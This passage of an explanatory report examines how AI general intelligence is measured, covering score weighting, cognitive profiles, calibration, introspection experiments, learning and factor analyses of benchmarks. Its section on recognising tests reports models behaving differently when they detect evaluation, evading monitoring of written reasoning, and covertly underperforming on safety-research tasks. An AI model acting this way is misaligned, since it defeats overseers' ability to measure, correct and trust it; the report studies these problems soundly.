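where s is the result for an ability and w is its weight. The results add up to 570, so equal weights give 570/10 = 57%. Someone who thinks that academic skills matter most might double the weights of knowledge, literacy and mathematics. This adds 290 to the top of the fraction and 3 to the bottom, and the score becomes 860/13, or about 66%. Doubling the weights of the three memory categories instead gives 650/13 = 50%. Neither choice is extreme, yet the results differ by 16 points.

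GPT-5 does at least as well as GPT-4 in every category, so changing the weights changes only the size of GPT-5's lead, not the order of the two models. The lead is 30 points with equal weights, about 32 with the academic weights and about 25 with the memory weights.

The choice of weights can determine whether GPT-5 ranks above a more balanced system. A system that scored 60% in all ten categories would have an overall score of 60% under any weighting, which would put it ahead of GPT-5 with equal weights and behind it with the academic weights.

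Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the categories equally to emphasise breadth and to avoid assuming that human patterns hold for machines. In people, on-the-spot reasoning strongly predicts results on other mental tests, which would be a reason to give it extra weight, but they point out that this may not be true of AI systems. Equal weighting is also a judgment, since it treats speed as being as important as reasoning. Within the categories, the weights are unequal. Transcribing speech is worth 4 points and planning is worth 1, so a system gains more from being able to transcribe than from being able to plan. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their weights are one of many reasonable choices. Some indices that combine many benchmarks estimate the weights statistically instead.

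### When a strength cannot offset a weakness

In any weighted average, a strength in one ability can make up for a weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a condition they compare to amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the total.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, instead changes how the category scores are combined. He argues that the parts of a mind depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for example, and learning needs long-term memory. As in a complex machine, one weak part can limit the whole. On this view, a general intelligence must be adequate at everything essential, and strength in other areas doesn't make up for failing at any of it.

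The geometric mean is one way to put this into numbers. It multiplies n results and takes the nth root. A system that scores 50% in each of two abilities gets 50% on both the ordinary average and the geometric mean. A system with 90% and 10% also averages 50%, but its geometric mean is √(90 × 10) = 30%. The harmonic mean penalizes the imbalance more and gives 18%. If any result is zero, the geometric mean is zero, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage lowers its overall score from 57% to 0%.

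Fourati does not choose one of these means. He uses a formula that covers all of them:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and with p = −1 it is the harmonic mean. The lower p is, the less a strength can offset a weakness. Fourati calculates M(p) for the whole range from −1 to 1 and averages the results. His coherence-adjusted score is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. (He used the version of the results with 5 points for working memory.)

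Zeros would reduce half of this range to zero, so Fourati replaces each one with a millionth of full marks. This raises his geometric mean for GPT-5 from 0 to 16%, but the result depends on the replacement value. A thousandth would have given 31%, and a billionth 8%. The final score is less sensitive to this choice. It would be about 22% with true zeros and about 29% with a thousandth.

The coherence-adjusted score depends heavily on whether any category scores zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that differs only in scoring 30% instead of 0% for long-term memory storage. The ordinary average rises from 58% to 61%, while the coherence-adjusted score rises from 24% to about 55%. He takes this as a sign that memory storage was the bottleneck. However, 30% is only 3 of the category's 10 points, which a model could earn by passing the tests on remembering stories, films and past conversations.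 Because the pass marks are strict, a small improvement in memory could more than double the score if it lifts a model over them, while a considerable improvement that falls short could leave the score unchanged.

The boundaries between categories matter just as much. If storage and retrieval formed one category, as they do on McGrew's list, GPT-5 would score 20% in it and would have no zeros. Its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 54% with the same test results.

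Fourati's argument also requires every category to be essential. Someone with full marks in nine categories and zero in the tenth averages 90% but has a coherence-adjusted score of about 38%. That score may be fair for a system that forgets everything between conversations. But a deaf person with full marks in everything except auditory processing would also get 38%, and nobody would conclude that they lack general intelligence. People can reasonably treat some abilities as indispensable and others as optional, but the formula applies the same penalty for a zero in any category.

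Fourati supports the lower scores by comparing them with results on other tests. GPT-5's 24% is closer than its ordinary average of 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's grid puzzles. The Pro version solved about 18% of these, and the standard version with high reasoning effort about 10%. GPT-4's 7% is close to the roughly 6% it got on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a test's designers choose how hard it is, and an easier set of puzzles would have matched the ordinary average. Fourati concedes that no single number can capture general intelligence, and suggests publishing both kinds of score along with the curve of M(p).

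### Google DeepMind's profiles

Burnell and colleagues propose no grand total. Their framework, published in March 2026, divides general intelligence into ten faculties. Eight are basic:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or knowledge and control of one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulsive response

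The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite faculties that draw on several basic ones at once.

Their evaluation has three stages. Evaluators first give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty, which should vary in format and difficulty. The questions have never been public, and an independent party checks both the tasks and the results. Next, a large and demographically representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms in each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

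The percentage of people a system outperforms is easier to interpret than points for passing subtests, because it means the same thing in every faculty, but it can give a misleading impression of what is normal. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that is above the human median in all ten faculties, and say that it matches at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median in all ten. The proportion would be 1 in 1,024 if the faculties were unrelated, and 1 in 11 if scores were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of faculties. Such a system would therefore be more consistent than most people. Conversely, a system that falls below the median in one or two faculties may have an ordinary human profile, although Burnell and colleagues expect it to struggle in at least some real situations.

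Profiles still require someone to combine a system's results within each faculty, such as its scores on various reasoning tasks, and Burnell and colleagues leave open whether to do this with a simple average or a statistical model. But profiles avoid a fixed set of weights across faculties, so a company choosing a system to answer customer complaints can look mainly at social cognition, while a mathematician can ignore it.

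When the framework was published, it included profiles of three invented systems but no results for real ones. Burnell and colleagues thought that several areas had too few tests and that too many existing tests were public. In a blog post also titled *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data science competitions, to fill the five largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Entrants had from March 17 to April 16 to design tests and try them on leading models. Google offered $200,000 in prizes and planned to announce the results on June 1. The contest could supply tests for the first stage, but a profile would still require the human sample.

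### Human categories and machine abilities

The AGI Score and the DeepMind framework are both based on research on the human mind and have ten categories each, but the categories are very different. GPT-5 earned 29 of its 57 points on the AGI Score in general knowledge, literacy and mathematics. Burnell and colleagues make none of these a separate faculty in the DeepMind framework. They put knowledge under memory, reading under perception and writing under generation. They do make social cognition a faculty, while the AGI Score has 2 points for theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, and tests other social skills only as part of broader subtests. An equal-weight average over the DeepMind faculties would therefore measure something different from the AGI Score. Choosing the categories sets much of the weighting, because the number of categories devoted to an area largely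 determines its share of the total.

CHC theory partly protects the AGI Score from arbitrary choices. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* observes that the people proposing the score cannot revise the theory to suit a verdict about AI. But they still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how to treat memory and different kinds of input, and how to weight and add up the results, and the theory's long record with human test-takers is not evidence for those decisions.

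One choice was how much weight to give pictures and sound. At least 30 of the 100 points require a system to handle images, video or audio: all 20 for visual and auditory processing, 8 of the 10 for working memory, and 2 for the picture version of the Raven's test. A text-only system could therefore never score above 70%, however well it reasoned. GPT-4, as evaluated, could not process images or audio. At least 12 points of GPT-5's 30-point lead over it come from new kinds of input and output: 10 from visual and auditory processing, and 2 from working memory for images and for combinations of media. Those points reflect real gains in versatility, but they also mean that the rise from 27% to 57% does not show a doubling of thinking ability.

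Some human categories also have no obvious counterpart in a machine. A language model receives text already divided into chunks of characters, rather than reading it by eye, so it can understand an essay and still have trouble counting the letters in a word. Hendrycks and colleagues note a similar mismatch in drawing. An AI system produces an image by direct computation, whereas people can picture simple things mentally but often need tools to express anything complicated. They still include drawing as an approximate measure of imagination.

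Memory is the hardest case, and the two groups disagree on what a test of it should measure. A language model can draw on its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and on the knowledge it absorbed in training. Suppose a model answers a question about last week's meeting by rereading the entire transcript. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as using working memory to make up for missing long-term storage. They call such substitutions "capability contortions" and argue that this one takes a lot of computation, can overload the model's attention, and breaks down on tasks that take days or weeks. Burnell and colleagues in effect argue that the division into short-term and long-term memory describes the human brain and may not apply to AI, so a test should measure only how much a system remembers, for how long and how accurately. If rereading does break down over long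 periods, a sufficiently long test would show it without any rule about how the system must remember. The AGI Score's rule therefore matters most on shorter tasks, where rereading works.

### Tools and speed

Hendrycks and colleagues forbid internet search in the tests of common sense, long-term memory storage and hallucination, but allow it for questions about current affairs. They restrict search because a model that looks up every fact may answer correctly without being able to recall anything reliably. Search engines also can't retrieve private experiences they have never indexed.

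Burnell and colleagues would test the complete system, including its built-in tools, because that is what people actually use. Testing the model alone may also be difficult, since developers often do not disclose how their products work and the parts may not be separable. They acknowledge that a model would then seem to become more intelligent whenever someone improved the software around it. A test of historical knowledge would also turn into a test of searching. At a minimum, they require that the people in the comparison group get the same tools.

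For GPT-5, this dispute matters most in two categories, long-term memory storage, worth 10 points, and avoiding invented answers, worth 4. GPT-5 has none of these 14 points, so if tools solved both problems completely, its total score would rise from 57% to 71%. The rules give internet search as an example of a forbidden tool, but do not specify whether a built-in file of notes that a model can consult in later sessions counts as one.

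The two groups differ most in how they treat speed. The AGI Score gives speed a tenth of its points, in line with human intelligence tests. Both models pass the speed tests for reading, writing and simple arithmetic but fail the other seven, which include reacting to a signal, comparing pictures and moving a mouse pointer. Time spent on unnecessary thinking counts against a model, but a model that reads a thousand times faster than a person gets the same single point as one that reads at human speed.

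Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten faculties because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, so a model could gain points by moving to faster chips without becoming more intelligent. They recommend measuring speed alongside every faculty, since a system that fixes a software fault in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. That seems better than scoring speed as a separate category, but removing the category would make little difference to the totals. GPT-5 would score 54 out of 90, or 60%, and GPT-4 would stay at about 27%.

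### The grader's judgment

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the AGI Score is a collection of task descriptions with examples, not a dataset or an automatic test, and that anyone can grade a system by hand. Where they name a dataset, they usually treat a good result on it as necessary but not sufficient. They sometimes treat it as sufficient, but only if the grader is satisfied that the model has not memorised the answers and still succeeds when the questions are rephrased.

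They regard this flexibility as a strength. A grader can always make up new questions and switch to better tests as they appear. This is a good answer to contamination and Goodhart's law, and it should help the score stay useful longer than a fixed benchmark.

The drawback is that two graders can reach different totals for the same model. They might disagree about whether a synthetic voice sounds natural, which is worth 2 points, or one might test memory with an easy story and the other with a confusing one. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and suggest that readers decide whether a grader's judgment is reasonable. But readers can do that only if they can see the evidence. The two sets of Raven's patterns, for instance, are private, which protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking a subtest worth 4 points. The paper also does not report how closely independent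 graders agree, so nobody can tell whether a 3-point difference between two models is meaningful.

Burnell and colleagues ask for a measure of uncertainty on every result. They identify three sources of error: poorly designed tasks, tasks that do not isolate the intended faculty, and AI systems giving different answers to the same question. Several graders could score the same model repeatedly and publish the spread of their totals. This would show random variation and differences in judgment, but not whether the tasks measure the right abilities.

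## Tests of self-awareness and learning

Self-awareness is hard to score because the answer key must list facts about the system being tested, such as how likely its answer is to be right or what its network was representing a moment ago, and testers often don't know these facts. Learning is also hard to score because it is a change over time, so one round of questions can't separate what a system has just learned from what it already knew.

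Self-awareness has long been part of the idea of AGI. Burnell and colleagues recount that Shane Legg proposed the term in 2001 for a book that described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding". The AGI Score of Hendrycks and colleagues has no category for self-awareness, and its closest measure is the 4 points it gives for avoiding invented answers. The DeepMind framework comes closer with its faculty of metacognition, which covers a system's knowledge of its own abilities, limits and habits; monitoring, such as estimating the chance that an answer is right or noticing a mistake; and control, such as correcting the mistake. DeepMind published no results for real systems with the framework, so the evidence on self-awareness comes from separate experiments.

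### Four meanings of self-awareness

People use the word for at least four things, which call for different tests.

| Meaning | Example question | What testers can check the answer against |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | How likely is your answer to be right? | How often such answers are right |
| Situational awareness | What kind of system are you, and is this a test? | Known facts about the system and its use |
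| Introspection | Has anything just changed inside your network? | A change that the testers made themselves |
| Conscious experience | Does it feel like anything to be you? | Nothing that researchers agree on |

Tests exist for calibration, situational awareness and introspection, but none measures conscious experience. A system could have some of these four without the others. For example, a weather program that forecasts a 70% chance of rain, and sees rain on 70% of those days, is well calibrated, but nobody would call it self-aware. A single self-awareness score would therefore combine abilities that may have little to do with one another.

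### Knowing how much one knows

To test calibration, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private questions with four options each, and asked for a probability with every answer. The questions included spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic and exact words from well-known books. Some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. If p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

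Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time can expect a score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best result, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models did worse than the random guesser, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last with 0.367.

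Gemini 3.1 Pro and the volunteer had nearly equal Brier scores, but the volunteer was considerably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as good calibration, and Gemini answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, compared with the volunteer's 70.5%. Test-takers who know only their overall accuracy a, and state it as their confidence on every question, score a × (1 − a), which would be 0.143 for Gemini and 0.208 for the volunteer. Lower is better, and Gemini's actual score was 28% below this figure, while the volunteer's was about 50% below. One volunteer is a weak human baseline, but the comparison shows why a Brier score alone is a poor measure of self-knowledge.

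Calibration also depends on how hard the questions are. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found an average stated confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. Like people, the models were overconfident on hard question sets and underconfident on easy ones. To vary only the difficulty, the researchers had models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and minimum age would die. The models also stated the probability that their guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers checked these probabilities against American life tables. For the one-year range, the average stated probability was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

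Models that reason before answering did much better on this task. Across all four ranges, Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates averaged 53.4% when the true figure was 53.8%, while the older Claude Haiku 3's averaged 79.8% when the true figure was 53.0%. But a test's difficulty can change how well calibrated a model looks even when its self-knowledge is the same. A model that gives 80% confidence for every answer looks overconfident on a test where it gets 60% right, underconfident where it gets 95% right, and perfectly calibrated where it gets 80% right.

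Some newer models are still overconfident. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried.

A model can be well calibrated without introspection. It might have learned that answers to questions about exact wording are usually wrong, and lower its confidence on all such questions. Conversely, a badly calibrated model may have information that it does not report. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) examined activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. They contained a well-calibrated signal of whether the answer was right, but that signal was almost unrelated to the one behind the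 stated confidence.

### Reporting internal states

A chatbot can describe what it is like to think about the sea because it learned from human writing, in which people often describe their thoughts. It could produce the same description with or without an inner life, so the description is poor evidence of one. Anthropic's 2025 introspection experiments, which Lindsey (2026) describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, partly avoid this problem by changing the model's internal state and then asking the model about it.

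Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word such as "bread", then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a pattern representing bread. He then told the model that a researcher might plant a thought in its network, and asked whether it detected one. In some trials he added the bread pattern to the activations while the model responded, and in control trials he added nothing. To succeed, the model had to report a planted thought before mentioning the word, and then name the concept correctly. The prompt was the same in both kinds of trial, so it did not reveal whether a pattern had been added.

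With 50 randomly chosen words, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the network layer and injection strength that worked best. They reported no planted thoughts in 100 control trials, though the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no. Lindsey warns that only the detection and the name can count as verified. When a model adds that the thought felt like an intrusion, it may be making that up.

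Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open models, whose activations anyone can inspect, but their results suggest that the models detect less than Lindsey's successes might imply. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9% of usable trials and Llama in 31.7%, but neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it was "apple" in 75% of cases. If the model had partial access to the injected concept, its wrong guesses should resemble it. The repeated answer "apple" suggests that the model detects something unusual and then fills in a default word. In 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen under injection also reported that it felt as though it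 had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models detect changes to their activations in particular or anything out of the ordinary. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B often classified these as planted thoughts. Even when "manipulated text" was one of the possible answers, the models could not reliably distinguish it from an injection. Singh and colleagues could not run this test on the Claude models, because outsiders have no access to those models' activations. They also argue that even a perfect score would not show that a model monitors itself in any richer sense, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeds a threshold could also detect injections.

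The mechanism appears to be more complicated than such a rule. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced detection in Google's Gemma 3 27B to two groups of internal features. The first responds to planted thoughts and suppresses the second, which promotes the answer "no". A general push toward answering "yes" could not fully explain the results. The same study compared versions of the model from before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The earlier version claimed to detect a planted thought about 40% of the time whether or not there was one, while the later version had no false alarms. Suppressing the later version's trained refusals raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false alarm rate to 7.3%. A low introspection score may therefore partly reflect training that discourages models from claiming inner states.

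Small models may lack the ability altogether. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) made over 78,000 measurements on eight open models with at most 15 billion parameters, compared with 235 and 405 billion for Lederman and Mahowald's models. He measured how often a model's report rated a randomly chosen altered run as more likely to be altered than an unaltered one. Guessing would score 0.5, and these models scored 0.5007. Yet the activations of two of the models contained enough information for a simple classifier to tell altered runs from unaltered ones, with accuracies of 75% and 95.8%. A model trained to report such changes did so almost perfectly.

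Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), giving Llama 70B a document favourable to introspection lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, whereas such a document helped Qwen-32B. How the two models rank could therefore depend on which prompt the tester used.

Intervention experiments only partly answer the objection about human text. A model can learn from human writing how to describe a planted thought, but not which trials contain one. Success therefore shows that information about an internal state has reached the model's report. This doesn't establish that the model has experiences, since a car's oil light also reports an internal state. Lindsey and Ferrara both state that their experiments do not address consciousness.

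### Knowing one's situation, and recognising a test

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset in 2024, with more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. Among other things, a model had to recognise text it had written, predict its own behaviour, and tell whether a prompt came from a test or from real use. All 16 models did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Such a test partly measures ordinary knowledge, since a model can learn from its training data that it is a language model and which company made it. Burnell and colleagues concede that such self-knowledge might be a special case of world knowledge.

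The ability to recognise a test, known as evaluation awareness, can distort any other score. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 60% of the tests, testers will measure a rate of 0.4 × 10% = 4%. If a new version recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.5%. The model will seem eight times safer, although its behaviour in real use is the same. Ability scores can also rise or fall if a model puts more or less effort into what it takes to be a test.

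Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. In one of the examples OpenAI has published, a model given an impossible coding task considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its answer. In 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found explicit reasoning about being evaluated in 0.9% of samples from OpenAI's o4-mini and 2.3% from o3. After training meant to reduce covert misbehaviour, the rates rose to 5.5% and 4.5%. The models also misbehaved less, but Apollo Research cautions that this may be partly because they recognised more of the tests.

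Signs of evaluation awareness continued to increase in 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol had, according to Transformer, a publication on AI policy. Astra writes down less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of evaluation awareness may be higher still. Apollo Research tested Astra before its release and concluded that this awareness made Apollo's results less informative. OpenAI then reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

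Counts of such remarks measure the ability imperfectly. They miss any recognition that the model does not write down, and OpenAI has found that Astra-class models can evade monitoring of their written reasoning under adversarial conditions. Counts taken only during tests also lack a control group. A model that suspected a test in every conversation would have a very high rate without being able to tell tests from real use. Measuring the ability requires the rates in both tests and real use, just as the injection experiments need control trials.

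A model's score can also depend on a task's apparent purpose. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items on coding tasks framed as safety research and about 16% on otherwise matched tasks framed as capabilities research (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol showed no such gap, so a test using only the safety framing could have made the newer model look less capable than it was.

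### Learning in one session and keeping it for the next

A language model can learn a new rule from a few examples in its context window and apply it for the rest of the conversation, but it loses the rule when the conversation ends unless something has stored it. Burnell and colleagues observe that many current systems learn only during training or within the context, and argue that robust systems should also be able to learn and retain new skills over time.

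Learning within one session is the easier kind to test. The DeepMind framework lists six varieties:

- forming concepts
- associating things that occur together
- learning from rewards and punishments
- learning by watching others
- learning by practice
- learning a language

A tester could invent material for each of these and finish in an afternoon. Models have become good at some of this. GPT-6 Astra matched humans on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* (2026). But matching people in one session doesn't show whether a system would start the next session as a beginner.

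To measure both learning and retention, a tester needs three scores on the same kind of task: b before any instruction, a straight after it, and d in a later session. Then

learning = a − b

retention = (d − b) / (a − b)

A test of learning can't use the final score alone. A model that improves from 20% to 80% and scores 50% a week later has gained 60 points and retained half of the gain. If it scores 20% a week later, it learned just as much but retained nothing. A model that starts at 85%, reaches 90% and stays there has a higher final score than in either of these cases, but it gained only 5 points.

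Tests of continual learning, in which a system acquires skills one after another, must also repeat earlier tests, because neural networks often lose older skills when they train on new ones. Suppose a system learns three tasks in turn and scores 80% on each straight after learning it. If it scores 50% on the first and 70% on the second after learning the third, it has lost an average of 20 points on the earlier tasks. Some forgetting is useful, however. Burnell and colleagues list removing outdated information as an ability in its own right. An assistant without this ability might keep sending parcels to a customer's old address.

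The AGI Score allots 10 points to long-term memory storage, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 earned none of them. The tasks include recalling stories and lists, applying a user's corrections later without a reminder, and carrying out a previously learned procedure when given only its name. Learning an unstated rule from feedback within a session is worth only 1 point, which counts toward reasoning. None of the memory tasks tests whether a model still has its older skills after learning new ones, so the category measures retention better than continual learning.

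The AGI Score's rules leave open whether external memory, such as a file of notes, should count. If a user wants an assistant to remember an allergy, it doesn't matter whether the information is stored in the network or in a file. The distinction matters more for claims about learning. Notes can record what a system can put into words, such as the allergy or the steps of a procedure, but they may not capture the kind of skill a person gains from weeks of practice.

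Testers could therefore run each system with and without its notes, and include tasks where written facts help little, such as getting steadily better at an unfamiliar type of puzzle. A system that improves only at recalling facts is good at storing and retrieving information. If it also gets better at the puzzles when it has its notes, the complete system has learned, even if the network inside it has not changed.

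## Statistical analyses of whether AI systems have one general ability

If AI systems have one general ability, a model that scores higher than others at mathematics should also tend to score higher at history, law and coding. Psychologists developed factor analysis to look for such patterns in human test results, and since 2023 researchers have applied it to AI benchmark scores. These studies have found between one and eight factors.

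### How factor analysis works

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared the results of 591 language models on 12 tests. The table gives the correlations between four of these tests. A correlation of 1 means that scores on two tests rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| | Word problems | Mathematical knowledge | European history | US history |
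|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 1 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| European history | 0.68 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.97 |
| US history | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 1 |

The word problems come from GSM8K and the other questions from MMLU. All the correlations are positive, so the simplest explanation is a single factor, an unobserved quantity that affects every test:

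score on test i = λᵢ × F + eᵢ

Here the scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and F is the system's level on the factor. The loading λᵢ is the strength of the factor's effect on the test, and eᵢ is everything specific to that test. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings. An analyst can therefore work back from three correlations to a loading:

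λ₁² = r₁₂ × r₁₃ / r₂₃

For the word problems, this gives 0.80 × 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.68, so the factor accounts for 68% of the variance in word-problem scores. The loading is the square root of 0.68, or 0.82. The same calculation gives loadings of 0.97 for mathematical knowledge and 0.82 for European history.

The US history test's correlations with the two mathematics tests both imply a loading of about 0.8, which is consistent with a single factor. If that factor explained all the correlations, the two history tests would correlate at about 0.82 × 0.8 = 0.66, but they correlate at 0.97. They must share something else, which a second factor could represent. For example, both ask multiple-choice questions about intricate historical passages.

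Adding factors always improves the fit, so analysts need a rule for when to stop. Most rules use eigenvalues, which measure how much variance each successive dimension accounts for, with one test's variance as the unit. This table's four eigenvalues add up to 4, with the first about 3.4 and the second about 0.4. Kaiser's rule keeps only dimensions with eigenvalues above 1, because anything smaller accounts for less variance than a single test. Here it would keep one factor and ignore the extra link between the history tests. Horn's parallel analysis, a stricter rule, generates random tables of the same size and keeps a dimension only if its eigenvalue is larger than the corresponding random one.

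### One factor without one ability

In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a strong general factor can arise without any general ability. Suppose that a mind has a great many small, independent elements, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests then correlate simply because their selections overlap. If one test draws on a share p of the elements and another on a share q, they have a share pq in common on average, and their expected correlation is

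r = pq / √(p × q) = √p × √q

A single factor with loadings √p and √q would produce the same correlation, so a table of correlations can't show which explanation is right. Tests that each draw on half of the elements would correlate at 0.5. Ilić and Gignac give 0.45 to 0.50 as the usual average correlation between human mental tests, and 0.73 as the average for the models they studied. On Thomson's account, the AI tests would each draw on about 73% of the elements. In a language model, the elements might include following instructions, recognising a question format or keeping track of who did what in a sentence.

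Under both explanations, high scorers should do well on a new test that resembles the old ones. But strengthening a single ability should raise every score, while strengthening a few of Thomson's elements should raise scores only on tests that use them.

### Four analyses of benchmark scores

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first attempt at such an analysis, three years before the DeepMind framework. It covered the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large public collection of evaluations. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A rule that balances fit against simplicity pointed to three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text). Together they explained 82% of the variance. With so few models, the fit was poor, at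 0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90, but a second method that handles small samples better found similar factors.

One result counts against a single general ability. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to carry out requests instead of just continuing a text, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling (−0.50). The second correlation depends heavily on two small instruction-tuned models with extremely low scores, and weakens to about −0.3 without them. The researchers also did not randomly assign models to instruction tuning, so other differences between the models may contribute to both correlations.

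Ilić and Gignac had a far larger sample. They took 3,862 AI models from a public repository and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They expected a general factor with four narrower abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory beneath it, but fitting that structure gave negative variances, which are impossible. A single factor, which parallel analysis supported, also fitted badly. Their final statistical model has a general factor, a narrower one for knowledge and reading, and extra links between three pairs of very similar tests. The general factor accounts for 66% of the variance, compared with 40–50% in typical human samples.

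Part of the difference from humans may come from the tests. The AI tests had a median of 300 questions, and models do not get tired, so the scores contained little random error. All 12 tests also used text and included none of the spatial puzzles found in human test batteries. Neither factor seems to explain the whole difference, because the six shortest AI tests still correlated at 0.63 on average, while the verbal parts of the Wechsler scales correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people.

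The correlations between individual tests fit poorly with the abilities the tests are said to measure. The lowest, 0.35, is between two tests built from the same pool of elementary mathematics questions, one meant to measure reasoning and the other mathematical achievement. Both tests are short and therefore noisy, but the standard correction for noise raises the correlation only to 0.44. HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, has a correlation of 0.82 with a test of US history.

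The general factor also correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model's network. Performance rose most steeply with size below about 10 billion parameters. The factor may therefore largely measure model size.

Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tested that possibility on 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems. For each task he fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its size, then subtracted the prediction from the actual score. A model that scored 60% where its size predicted 55% would have a remainder of +5. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 for the original scores and 0.48 for the remainders. Size therefore explains some of the correlation between tasks, but the remaining correlation is about as strong as that between tests given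 to people.

Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is mainly a stand-in for size. In his analysis without adjustments, one factor explained 72% of the common variance, which is the variance explained by all the factors together. His preferred model adjusts for size and also rescales the scores, stretching differences near the top and bottom of the range. Its largest factors explain 41%, 36% and 14%. Rescaling without adjusting for size gave almost the same result, 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling broke up the dominant factor and the adjustment for size added little. His preferred model did balance fit and simplicity better than the rescaled model without size. It also predicted held-out tasks with smaller average errors than an earlier method, although chance could explain the difference.

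Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors in the results of 60 models on 44 tasks. To decide how many factors to keep, they used Kaiser's rule and required the factors to account for 85% of the variance. With the help of two language models, they gave the factors names such as long-document comprehension, specialist knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. When they removed 30% of the models at random, all eight factors reappeared with little change.

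Some of the eight factors are weak, however. The largest loading on "social and ethical judgment" is 0.38, so the factor explains about 14% of the variance in even the task most closely tied to it. Across 13 models, the average of the eight factor scores also matched ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, less closely than a plain average of the task scores did (rank correlations of 0.73 and about 0.86). The factors are more useful for seeing how two models with similar ratings differ.

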